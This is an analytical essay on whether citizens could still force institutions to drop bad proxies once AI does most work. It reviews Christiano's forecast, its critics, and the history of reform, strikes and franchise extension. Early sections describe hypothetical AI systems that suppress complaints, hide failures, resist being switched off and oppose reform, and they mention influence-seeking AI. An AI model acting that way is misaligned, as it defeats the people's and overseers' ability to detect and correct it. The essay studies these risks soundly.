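# Whether democratic pressure could still force correction once AI systems run many functions

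## What proxy drift is and what reversing it requires

Governments, companies and public agencies often cannot measure what people want from them, so they measure something related that is easier to count and base decisions on that. This substitute measure is called a proxy. Test scores are a proxy for education, and Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) adds step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Proxy drift is the slow movement of an institution toward its proxy and away from the goal. A correction happens when people change or drop a proxy, or the system that uses it, because the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

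Citizens of democracies have forced corrections through elections, strikes, protests, lawsuits and reporting. One explanation is that governments and employers needed the people who were complaining. AI systems may come to do much of the work that made those people necessary, and researchers disagree about whether public pressure would still work if that happened.

Suppose, as an example of proxy drift, that a school district ranks its schools by their pupils' scores on a yearly test of reading and arithmetic. At first the ranking helps, because weak schools learn that they are weak and teach more reading. Once the easy gains run out, teachers replace science and music lessons with test practice, and scores keep rising while pupils learn less, though no one in the district chose that result.

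The philosopher Neth uses a simple model, published by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020, to show why the early gains can turn into losses. The true value of a situation depends on many features, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. If every feature uses resources, then pushing the proxy to its maximum drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. In Neth's example there are two goods, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who counts only x will end up with about 4.25 of x and no y. That is a loss for anyone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. So a crude proxy can still be worth having where things are bad to begin with,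 and how much harm it does depends on how far the neglected goods can fall. The result covers only the long run, so it doesn't show how fast the damage arrives.

### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could make this familiar fault impossible to repair. Part II of the essay is about AI systems that come to seek influence for its own sake. Part I, "You get what you measure", is about proxies, and its argument has four stages.

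Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote cannot do this, because no quick signal shows whether Bob decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it finds good strategies by searching through enormous numbers of them and scoring the results.

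People would respond by giving AI systems proxies. For a while, people would maintain these proxies by noticing abuses, choosing better measures and adding restrictions case by case. This second stage looks much like ordinary regulation.

In the third stage, the system becomes too complex for people to work out what to fix by reasoning. They have to hand the repairs to trial and error as well, which again needs something easy to measure. Christiano's examples show how drift can weaken democratic pressure by damaging the means of detecting it. Police forces that aim to drive down complaints end up suppressing them and hiding their failures, and laws that officials tune to look responsive end up weakening the public's ability to see the problems.

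In the fourth stage, Christiano expects large attempts at reform to be opposed by the combined effect of millions of systems, each pursuing a simple target. The systems would not need to conspire. Sam Clarke (2020) explains why in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*. Switching off a system that has been raising the public's reported sense of security will lower that number, so a system built to raise it has a reason to resist. Clarke also thinks the system's breadth matters. A policing system that only had to minimize complaints by the end of the day would have no use for a long propaganda campaign, though it might better protect people who do not file complaints.

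Christiano describes the politics of this world only briefly. There is no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while. Populist movements push for reform, but mostly in the wrong direction. Some states slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

All of this is a forecast, and Christiano offers no data for it. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to try to do what their users intend) well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay describes what he thought likely if they failed. Tobias Baumann objected in the same discussion that organizations have always chased what is easy to measure, that society usually keeps this habit in check to some degree, and that AI could make it better or worse. Christiano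 conceded that AI need not be biased toward measurable goals; he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

The historical evidence shows how drift begins better than how it ends. Clarke's best example is CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, which affects officers' pay and promotion. By his account, which rests on a podcast, New York's reported crime was down 80 percent in one year, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. Officers had been leaving crimes out of the record or misreporting them. But people found out, and Clarke notes that human institutions are open enough for such tampering to come to light. He calls his wider set of precedents far from decisive.

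### The five steps of a correction

Reversing drift takes more than good information. In the school district, a correction would have to go through five steps:

1. Someone notices the harm. Parents find that children with good scores cannot follow a newspaper article.
2. Someone traces it to a cause. The parents establish that the ranking is to blame, and not a bad textbook or a shortage of teachers.
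3. People demand a change. They ask the school board to drop the ranking.
4. People make refusal costly. Board members who say no stand to lose their seats, or teachers strike, or a judge threatens a penalty.
5. Someone carries the change out. The board votes, and the schools then actually stop drilling.

A correction that stalls at any of these steps leaves the proxy in place, and Christiano's scenario contains an obstacle at each one. Suppressed complaints keep people from noticing the problem. Rising wealth makes it hard to agree on the cause, and reform movements then demand the wrong thing. The prospect of falling behind other countries gives a government a reason to refuse reform, whatever its voters threaten. The obstacle to carrying out a change appears in Part II, where leaders of a heavily automated state give an order and nothing happens.

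Contestation, meaning open challenge through votes, courts, the press or protest, can help at every step. Leverage, meaning the losses people can impose on those in charge by withholding cooperation, acts almost entirely on the last two. Employers rarely learn anything new from a strike, but they lose money by refusing the strikers' demands. Officials who will not enforce a policy can stop it even when attempts to vote it down have failed. If those in charge no longer depended on human work, the most direct damage would be to these last two steps. The sections below, on strikes, taxes, protest, elections, courts and the press, therefore test mainly whether people could still penalize refusal and get a change carried out.

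### Whether people would see the harm and regulate

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm and that people tend to stop uses that are plainly bad, though he admitted that the second expectation is less reliable. Still, he expected unprecedented support for preventing a slow catastrophe because the harm itself would be unprecedented.

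Ngo gave several reasons to think this support would succeed. Even the biggest companies can do little against punitive laws once politicians and the public turn on them. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily, though the risks there are much smaller. An AI police system could not easily stop outside surveys from revealing its failures unless it had broad human-like reasoning, in which case the danger would be the better-known one of a capable AI with the wrong goals. An automated economy might also be more transparent than today's, since planners could track far more of it. Ngo saw no reason why the millions of optimizers should all push the same way, and he expected their effects mostly to cancel out.

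Ngo doubted that voters and politicians press institutions hard enough to drive them toward a proxy, and remarked that he would be happy if public opinion had any reasonable ability to change the police, the military or the bureaucracy. If he is right, such institutions may drift less than Christiano feared, but the public would also have little power to correct them if they drifted for some other reason, such as a minister's decision to automate them.

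Christiano replied that Ngo had misread him and that he had never meant narrow systems with little understanding of the world. Ngo then added a note to his post withdrawing full endorsement of the section. Christiano argued that organizations with measurable goals succeed more often and so come to control a growing share of resources, and that AI makes such goals even easier to pursue. He said he was not predicting fiercer competition. He agreed that people might benefit enormously in the meantime, but he worried that humans, who now do nearly all the deliberate steering of the future, would do a shrinking share of it. A regulator could win every case against a harmful product without changing that trend.

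The two then argued over whether people would notice in time. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use to train a system from the slow, expensive study of what it does once in use. He imagined whole academic disciplines spending years on such study, and thought a system would be poor at fooling tests it had never trained on. Christiano expected a much smaller gap between the two kinds of measurement, because developers would look for training methods that also do well on the later tests. They did not settle the question, though Ngo ended more sympathetic to the argument than he began. Both agreed that much depended on how trained systems' goals carry over to new situations, which neither could demonstrate.

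*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (grue_slinky, 2019) argues from history that people apply a new method everywhere, soon see where it gives absurd results and stop using it there, usually without much harm. Its example is the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The critique adds that by the end of the 2010s, with a lot of machine learning already in use, there was no particular sign of Christiano's scenario.

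Commenters answered both points. Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore without consequence, whereas Christiano was writing about systems that act on the world before anyone has checked the result. And the scenario applies to a time when AI handles most of the economy (one commenter imagined more than 90 percent), so its absence in 2019, when AI had very little economic effect, was weak evidence either way. But if the scenario can only be observed once AI runs most of the economy, the forecast is hard to test while correction is still easy.

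Clarke's essay is the fullest answer to the claim that people would notice and fix the problem. He lists five mechanisms that could keep a bad proxy in place after some people have recognized it:

- Each company or government loses ground to rivals if it gives up the system alone.
- Those who profit from the system lobby against rules.
- Honest disagreement persists, because the measurable indicators all look good.
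- Society comes to depend on the system, and people lose the skills to replace it.
- The systems themselves resist change.

Rivalry, lobbying and honest disagreement are ordinary in democratic politics, and by themselves they seem more likely to delay a correction than to prevent it permanently. Dependence on AI is a more serious obstacle. Clarke compares it to dependence on electricity: if people learned that electricity would make the long-run future worse, they would fund research and modify the grid, but they would hardly switch it off. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, he expects societies would save money by closing the schools that train people for those jobs.

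Climate change is his clearest case of people seeing a harm and failing to stop it. Scientists reached a consensus in the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to warming. Clarke reports that five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying to weaken European climate law. People had noticed the harm, traced its cause and demanded a change, but correction was still late and partial. The pressure had some effect, since Europe did pass climate laws.

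Some of the optimism about AI depends on the same condition. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would quickly use it to reverse problems like manipulation by social media companies chasing clicks. He added that if people had lost the power to reverse things, the loss of control would be nearly complete. Ngo has since moved closer to this concern. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he argues that efficient arrangements often leave people reliant on others, and describes autonomy as roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile.

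Dantzig could end his experiment because he had both ordered the menu and seen that it was absurd. In a city or a state, parents, patients and voters usually see the harm, while a board, a company or a ministry decides whether to stop it. Ngo and the 2019 critique give fair reasons to expect that many people would see the harm, but neither explains what would oblige those in charge to listen if they no longer needed the people who complained.

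## Why those in power have conceded reforms

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base an account of AI risk on the idea that those in power give way to people they need. They argue that governments, markets and cultures have served human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy (explicit control). Institutions also need human work, thought and obedience to function, which pushes them toward what people want even when nobody is steering them (implicit alignment). Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

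### How dependence ties institutions to people

A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If it recruits its police and soldiers from the population, it cannot mistreat the population too badly, because the recruits might refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Officials and judges also have some discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues see the same dependence in markets. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, so companies mostly serve people who earn their money by working.

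If AI did most of this work, those in power would no longer need people to do it, and implicit alignment would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to adopt AI for ordinary reasons, because it is cheaper, rivals are using it, and it does not disobey. Explicit control would weaken too. Employers could replace strikers, and consumers without wages would have less to spend. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. A government would also lose less by cutting back civil liberties, because its citizens would contribute less.

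Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing them out, would make people depend on the state for their income. They argue that this would give the state more leverage over its citizens at the same time as citizens were losing their leverage over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with reasoning and historical examples, and they admit that alignment of this kind is hard to measure, partly because there is no outside standard for it. The history also supports their claim less than they suggest. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, and they responded by using force to stop them from leaving. Depending on people is therefore not enough to make those in charge treat them well, unless the people can also withhold what others need from them. For the worst regimes, Kulveit and colleagues claim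 only that societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs, which would limit cruelty but not necessarily lead to reform.

### What refusal costs those in charge

A rough formula helps show what gives people leverage. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose people demand a reform and threaten to stop cooperating if they do not get it. Let p be the chance that enough of them act together, d the length of the stoppage in years, s the share of yearly output that it stops, and Y the yearly output. Refusing the demand then costs those in charge p × d × s × Y on average. If granting the reform would cost them C, they concede when

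p × d × s × Y > C.

Suppose yearly output is 100, the reform costs 2, and refusing it carries an even chance (p = 0.5) of a stoppage lasting a tenth of a year, or about five weeks (d = 0.1). If the stoppage would halt a share s of output, refusing has an expected cost of 5 × s, so those in charge concede only if s is above 0.4. If people can halt 60 percent of output, refusing costs 3 and the reform goes through. If machines do most of the work and people can halt only 10 percent, refusing costs 0.5 and those in charge will say no, even though the people are just as angry and well organized. To win with s = 0.1 at the same odds, they would have to hold out for nearly five months.

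Halting a smaller share of output could still cost more than a reform, because AI might also make the economy much larger. If output were 1,000 and the reform still cost 2, halting a tenth of output for five weeks would again cost more than the reform. But many reforms redistribute income, so their cost would probably rise with the economy.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Strikers may run out of savings before the five weeks end. Ministers may not personally share the factory owners' losses, and they may spend money on police to reduce p instead of granting anything. Besides lost output, those in charge fear things such as election defeats, court orders and violent crowds. The formula also has no term for what happens after the danger passes, when they could take the reform back. And C might be negative, since some rulers had their own reasons to share power.

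### What rulers stood to gain

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and covers three explanations for their rise. The first is economic growth that made societies more equal. When the gap between rich and poor narrows, a poor majority will vote for less redistribution, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. Owners of movable wealth have still less to fear, because they can take it abroad if taxes rise. The second is war, since governments offered the vote in return for soldiers and the taxes to pay them. The third is industry's need for educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to employers. Von Knebel doubts that this motive was strong for any single employer, because the gains took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy.

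He also gives three reasons democracies lasted. They seem to have grown faster, and one study he cites found that income per person rose by about 20 percent after countries democratized. They won more of their wars, perhaps because they chose them more carefully. And they handled information better than centralized states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough of it.

Von Knebel expects AI to weaken most of these advantages. Armies would need fewer citizens and employers fewer educated workers. An autocrat with AI could process information centrally and might even benefit from having all the data in one place. Wealth might concentrate among the owners of computing power and data, giving the rich more to lose from redistribution. He expects economic growth to continue, but research he cites found that growth helps protect democracies from starting to decline and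 does not help them once the decline has begun.

Von Knebel is skeptical of the view that rulers extended the vote mainly because they feared revolt. Across countries, he finds little connection between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. This is weak evidence against the theory. Gun ownership may help predict who would win a fight, but as defenders of the theory reply in his own account, a government might make concessions to avoid a damaging fight that it expected to win. Von Knebel also limited his review to changes that rulers started or helped along, which excludes revolutions, the cases where fear was most obvious. He does cite Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as places where elites acted to head off unrest. His doubt is most convincing as a warning that fear was rarely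 the only motive.

### The commitment problem

The best-known version of the fear argument is a mathematical model. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) asks why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote when they could have given them money. The vote looks more expensive, because a poor majority can tax the rich every year.

"Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains voting reform as a solution to a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because the promiser will have no reason to keep it later. The poor can revolt only in some years, when they are desperate or well organized. In such a year the rich can offer to share their income, but the poor refuse because they know the payments will stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes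 in quiet years too.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 80 percent of people are poor and earn 1 a year each, while the rich earn 6 each, so the average income is 2. The state can tax income at no more than 40 percent, because above that everyone would switch to work it cannot tax. If it collects 40 percent and shares the money equally, the poor end up with 1.4 each and the rich with 4.4. In a dangerous year, the poor can revolt and take over the economy. This destroys half of it, leaving the poor with 1.25 each a year from then on and the rich with nothing. Everyone values income next year at 90 percent of the same income this year.

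The poor would rather revolt, which is worth 1.25 a year to them, than carry on as before at 1, but they would prefer the vote, which brings them 1.4 every year. Suppose one year in ten is dangerous, and the rich offer money instead of the vote. The poor would get 1.4 this year and 1 in most later years, which is worth about 1.08 a year once they weigh the future as described. That is worse for them than revolt, so the rich have to grant the vote to prevent one.

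But if eight years in ten are dangerous, the rich will have to pay in most years anyway, so the offer is worth about 1.33 a year and the poor accept it. In this example, the poor accept when more than about 58 percent of years are dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a movement that is always dangerous is less likely to win the vote than one that is dangerous only now and then. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

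In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson corrected their earlier result. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in *The Journal of Politics*, the correction concerns Proposition 1, which states when the rich will grant the vote. In the example, if one year in five is dangerous and the poor expect to win the vote in the next crisis, taking the money and waiting is worth about 1.30 a year to them. That is better than revolt, so the rich can put off the vote. They cannot do so every time, because the poor would stop expecting the vote and revolt. The rich therefore grant it in some crises and not in others, and the original claim that they grant it at once is wrong in this case. If only one year in ten is dangerous, waiting is worth about 1.23 and the poor will not wait, so the rich grant the vote at once, as originally claimed.

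In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have power because they could seize the economy, whether or not the rich need their work. This partly contradicts Kulveit and colleagues. If machines replaced every worker and the poor grew poorer, they would have even more to gain from a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson find that inequality makes unrest harder to buy off, while von Knebel stresses that it makes democracy more expensive for the rich. Both could be true, in which case automation would give the poor more reason to demand change and the rich more reason to refuse it.

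The outcome would then depend on whether revolt was still possible. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every attempted revolt succeeds and that all the poor act together. Automated surveillance and weapons could undermine both assumptions. In the example, if a revolt destroyed more than 60 percent of the economy, the poor would be better off not revolting, and the rich could refuse every demand. Von Knebel mentions that cheap autonomous weapons might offset this by spreading to ordinary people, though they would spread to terrorists as well.

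Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back. They defend this by saying that people are harder to exclude once they have formed political parties, though they acknowledge that coups happen. In the history they recount, France introduced the vote for all men in 1849, but new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. The vote is a lasting commitment only if it is hard to take away, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make that easier.

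### Evidence from the Reform Acts

Much of the evidence comes from Britain. When Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He was trying to win over nervous landowners and had reason to say this whatever he believed, so the timing of reforms is better evidence than the speeches. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need for it. Opinion had changed by 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and Parliament raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

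Redistribution did follow. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent by 1927, although the First World War would have raised taxes during that period under almost any government.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the link more closely for the Reform Act of 1832. In the Swing riots, between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm workers in much of England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money and food from farmers. The riots peaked between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in it, and the rioters were not among them.

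Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by the reform-minded Whigs and Radicals, allowing for how each constituency had voted in the past. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points. Aidt and Franck say that this explains about half of the increase, which seems too high. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and 9.5 × 0.47 is about 4.5 points, a third of the 13.7-point increase.

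Their other methods produced larger effects. They matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, and found that the riots raised the reformers' share by about 14 points in the affected places, which would account for roughly three quarters of the national increase. The riots also spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent. Using only the differences in rioting explained by a constituency's distance from Sevenoaks, they estimated that each riot added about 2.5 points, enough to explain the whole increase.

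Places with riots may already have been turning toward reform for some other reason, but several checks make this less likely. The number of riots does not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before almost all of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect. The Sevenoaks estimate is less secure because distance from Sevenoaks is correlated with distance from many other things. When Aidt and Franck controlled for each constituency's latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks became a poor predictor of rioting, although a statistical test designed for weak predictors still found an effect.

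They think that voters who had seen the riots up close feared that radical politicians would recruit the rioters, and so supported a limited reform to satisfy the middle-class reformers who might otherwise lead a revolution. The Act gave the vote to more property holders, which increased the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, but it did not give the vote to the farm workers. Their case does not fit well with the view that people have leverage because they are needed, since they were protesting partly against machines that did their work. They frightened voters because they destroyed property and might join the radicals.

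Aidt and Franck do not claim that fear of revolution fully explains the Reform Act. The bill had to clear five hurdles, and they studied only the 1831 election. The Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform long before the riots. Aidt and Franck believe that without the fear of revolution, Parliament would still have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832.

Violence seems to have mattered less earlier, in the Commons vote of March 1831, when the bill passed by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that peaceful campaigning and mass support were important influences on how members of Parliament voted. Some members also backed the bill because their own counties would gain seats. Unrest in towns had some influence on members' votes, but unrest in the countryside had none. So the rural riots probably had their effect mainly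 by frightening local voters, and much less by influencing politicians in London.

Studies of many countries also tend to support the threat theory as an explanation of why the poor got the vote. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) examines European voting reforms between 1820 and 1938. It uses revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure how threatened a government felt, since a revolution next door can alarm rulers whatever is happening at home. The results fit the theory, and there is some evidence that war also led to reform. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) covers the whole world from the first representative institutions onward. It concludes, from the statistics and from what politicians said at the time, that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats.

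Evidence like this can make threats look more reliable than they are, because researchers who start from successful reforms may overlook protests that achieved nothing. In their Democratic Audit column *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Franck and co-authors quote the objection that most countries also had large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform. Threats seem to have made reform more likely without guaranteeing it.

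### Extending the vote without a threat

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that many of those who already had the vote gained from giving it to others. When few people can vote, politicians win by handing out favors to a small number of them. As more people get the vote, favors become too expensive, and politicians have to offer services that benefit everyone, such as clean water and sewers. Britain's growing towns badly needed such services in the nineteenth century.

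In another invented example, a hundred voters pay 1 each in tax. The government could spend the 100 on a sewer system worth 1.5 to each person, but a candidate can beat that plan by promising the money to just 51 voters, who would get almost 2 each. Any voter might be among the 49 left out, so voters can expect only 1 each on average. If another hundred people who are too poor to pay tax get the vote, a candidate needs 101 votes. The money then comes to less than 1 for each of those voters, so a candidate who promises the sewers wins. The original voters are better off on average than before, even though nobody threatened them.

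Lizzeri and Persico's theory explains why some members of the elite wanted reform before there was any danger, which the threat theory does not. The Whigs also had a reason to want reform without a threat from below, because they expected new middle-class voters to support them. But Lizzeri and Persico's theory has more trouble with the timing. Towns also needed sewers in the 1850s, when the Commons rejected reform, and it took a downturn and riots to change members' minds. The two explanations can both hold if some of the elite wanted a wider vote for their own reasons and unrest helped them win over the rest.

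Votes for women are the clearest case of reform that revolt does not explain. Przeworski found that governments extended the vote to women mainly for electoral reasons. Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020) groups countries by how women gained the vote. In 44 percent, they gained it gradually, after some men already had it. She argues that reform in these countries depended on politicians who faced competition and believed that most women would vote for them. In 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed votes for women. In another 15 percent, women gained the vote through a reform that included all citizens, and the rest were a mixture, often countries returning to democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class played a part, especially in votes for women.

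Rulers may also give up power without meaning to. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, observes that rulers who start with the upper hand should be able to prevent democracy, and argues that they often bring it about through their own errors.

These routes to reform do not depend on rulers needing the labor of the people who benefit, so they might survive automation better than strikes would. But politicians who extend the vote to gain supporters must already face elections they could lose, and the wealthy voters in Lizzeri and Persico's theory want public services that they cannot easily buy for themselves. If AI gave these voters private doctors, security and schools at little cost, they would have less reason to want a government that provided those services to everyone.

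## Strikes and the withdrawal of labor

A strike costs an employer money because sales stop while rent, interest and insurance still come due. Customers who cannot wait will buy from someone else. Strikers lose their wages, so each side tries to hold out until the other runs out of money or patience.

A strike's power depends less on how many people walk out than on how much output stops and how soon the employer can restart it without them. About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981. Because airliners cannot fly safely without controllers, this fairly small group could in principle have grounded the country's airlines. But the government had planned for a strike, and it kept much of the schedule going with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who stayed at work. Within days, President Ronald Reagan had fired more than 11,000 strikers.

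Some strikes stop a lot of work but cost the employer almost nothing. When teachers walk out, the school district still collects its taxes and saves on wages. The pressure comes from parents, who have to stay home with their children and may blame the school board.

### How oil weakened the miners

Coal put many workers in a position to stop other people's work. In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) explains that by the end of the nineteenth century, factories, trains and cities in the industrial countries ran on coal that came from a small number of coalfields along a few railways, canals and docks. Workers at the main junctions could help cut off the supply. A place where a few people can stop the work of many is called a chokepoint.

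Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries and twice the rate of tobacco workers, who had the second-highest rate. They usually worked in pairs underground, with little supervision, and often struck to protect that independence. Mitchell argues that their strikes worked because coal connected the mines to every factory, office and home that used steam or electric power. Strikes also spread easily from the mines to the railways, docks and ships.

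Strikes led some governments and owners to change how they dealt with workers. In 1889 two waves of miners' strikes in Germany shocked the new emperor, Wilhelm II, into dropping Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's hard line and backing labor reforms. He called an international conference on labor standards, and on the day it opened in March 1890, coal miners in England and Wales began a strike that grew to 260,000 people. In 1914 a massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, caused a crisis for the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines. The family hired Mackenzie King, a Canadian labor expert, to find a better way of managing workers. King warned that a sudden shutdown of mines and railways would paralyze a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. He later became prime minister of Canada and designed its welfare state.

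Mitchell concludes that the threat to coal supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programs and votes for all. His evidence is a series of episodes, so it cannot show how much of the result came from coal rather than other pressures. Wilhelm II, for example, was a new ruler already quarreling with Bismarck.

After the Second World War, American officials helped Western Europe switch from coal to Middle Eastern oil. They sent scarce steel to the Persian Gulf for a pipeline to the Mediterranean and drew on the Marshall Plan, the American program for rebuilding Europe. According to Mitchell, part of their justification was that this would weaken Europe's coal miners. If so, the switch is a rare case of a government using new technology partly to remove a chokepoint. Mitchell gives several reasons why oil was harder for workers to stop:

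| | Coal | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Getting it out of the ground | Many miners, working underground with little supervision | Natural pressure brings it up, so fewer workers, all above ground and near their managers |
| Moving it | Railways, with crews, loaders and stokers | Pipelines, pumping stations and tankers |
| Share that countries export | About 15 percent | 60 to 80 percent |
| What happens when one site stops | Most routes share a single main channel, so customers run short | Tankers change course and load somewhere else |

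Even the largest oil sites employed few people. Two million tons of oil a year passed through Tripoli in Lebanon, but a Lebanese official complained that one cotton mill there employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery combined.

Oil workers still found chokepoints. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut down a pumping station called K3, where the pipeline from Kirkuk split into two branches. K3 also supplied fuel to other pumping stations, so the union posted guards to stop gasoline from leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the strikers' food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and sent their leaders to prison. In Saudi Arabia, oil workers held a general strike in 1956 for a constitution and the right to form unions. The American-owned oil company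 identified the leaders to the security forces, who imprisoned or deported them.

The geographer Mazen Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, a critique of the book in which Mitchell developed this argument, takes such episodes as evidence against him. Workers did stop the oil, but they lost because companies and governments used violence, hired temporary workers and moved a pipeline away from a rebellious port. Labban also asks how governments could use oil cutoffs for political ends if the network was so hard to disrupt. He thinks Mitchell puts too much weight on the fuel itself and neglects the parties, newspapers and ideas that turned scattered strikes into a movement. He also accuses Mitchell of choosing cases selectively, saying the book plays down the American oil strikes of 1945 and 1946 and ignores the Mexican strikes that ended with the nationalization of the industry in 1938. Mitchell's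 earlier article does mention Mexico.

Iran is the hardest case for Mitchell. Jafari (2014), in *Reasons to Revolt*, describes how strikes by tens of thousands of oil workers in 1978 and 1979 paralyzed the state and prepared the way for the fall of the Shah. *Linkages of oil and politics*, a reply to Mitchell, argues that strikes on this scale cast doubt on any general claim that oil prevents workers from mobilizing. It adds that the oil workers failed to create an independent organization, and that the properties of oil cannot explain both this failure and the success of the strikes.

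The Iranian strikes fit part of Mitchell's account, however. When a strike stops one country's oil exports, its customers can send tankers to load elsewhere, but a ruler who depends on oil revenue still loses it. The move to oil seems to have taken leverage from workers in importing countries but left some with workers at the wells, if they could survive the government's response.

Britain is an example of the effect on an importing country. A miners' strike in early 1974 led a Conservative government to call an election, which it lost. Miners struck again in March 1984, stayed out for almost a year and went back without winning any concessions. Vettese (2022), in *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4*, notes that changes in Britain's energy system had strengthened the government by then. Power stations had large stocks of coal and could burn more oil. The miners were also divided, since many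 in Nottinghamshire kept working, so the change of fuel only partly explains the defeat.

### Which workers have won democracy

In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani summarizes his study testing the link between workers' position in the economy and democracy in many countries. He argues that governments listen to the rich because they need the tax revenue that comes from investment, and a rich investor can withhold money without anyone else's help. Poor people can withhold only their work, and they have to do it together. The damage they can do depends on their jobs, so workers in key industries, with scarce skills, or in large workplaces where they can organize easily have more power than farmhands scattered over many estates.

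Usmani measured this capacity for disruption by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. He compared it with the quality of democracy in dozens of countries over much of the modern period. Other things being equal, democracy improved as this share rose. A strong landlord class held democracy back, partly because landlords often relied on forced labor and could not move their land abroad. These were the two most consistent results, though he also found some evidence that education, inequality and democratic neighbors made democracy more likely.

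In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor have power when they might revolt. Usmani argues that they have power every working day because owners depend on their labor. If so, automation directly threatens that power.

Usmani's measure is indirect, though, because it counts people who could disrupt the economy, whether or not they ever did. Countries with many factory workers also have more cities, more railways and a different kind of ruling class, and statistical controls may not remove all these differences. In rich countries, the share of people working in these industries has been falling for decades, yet most of them still hold free elections, so factory workers may have mattered more for winning democracy than for keeping it.

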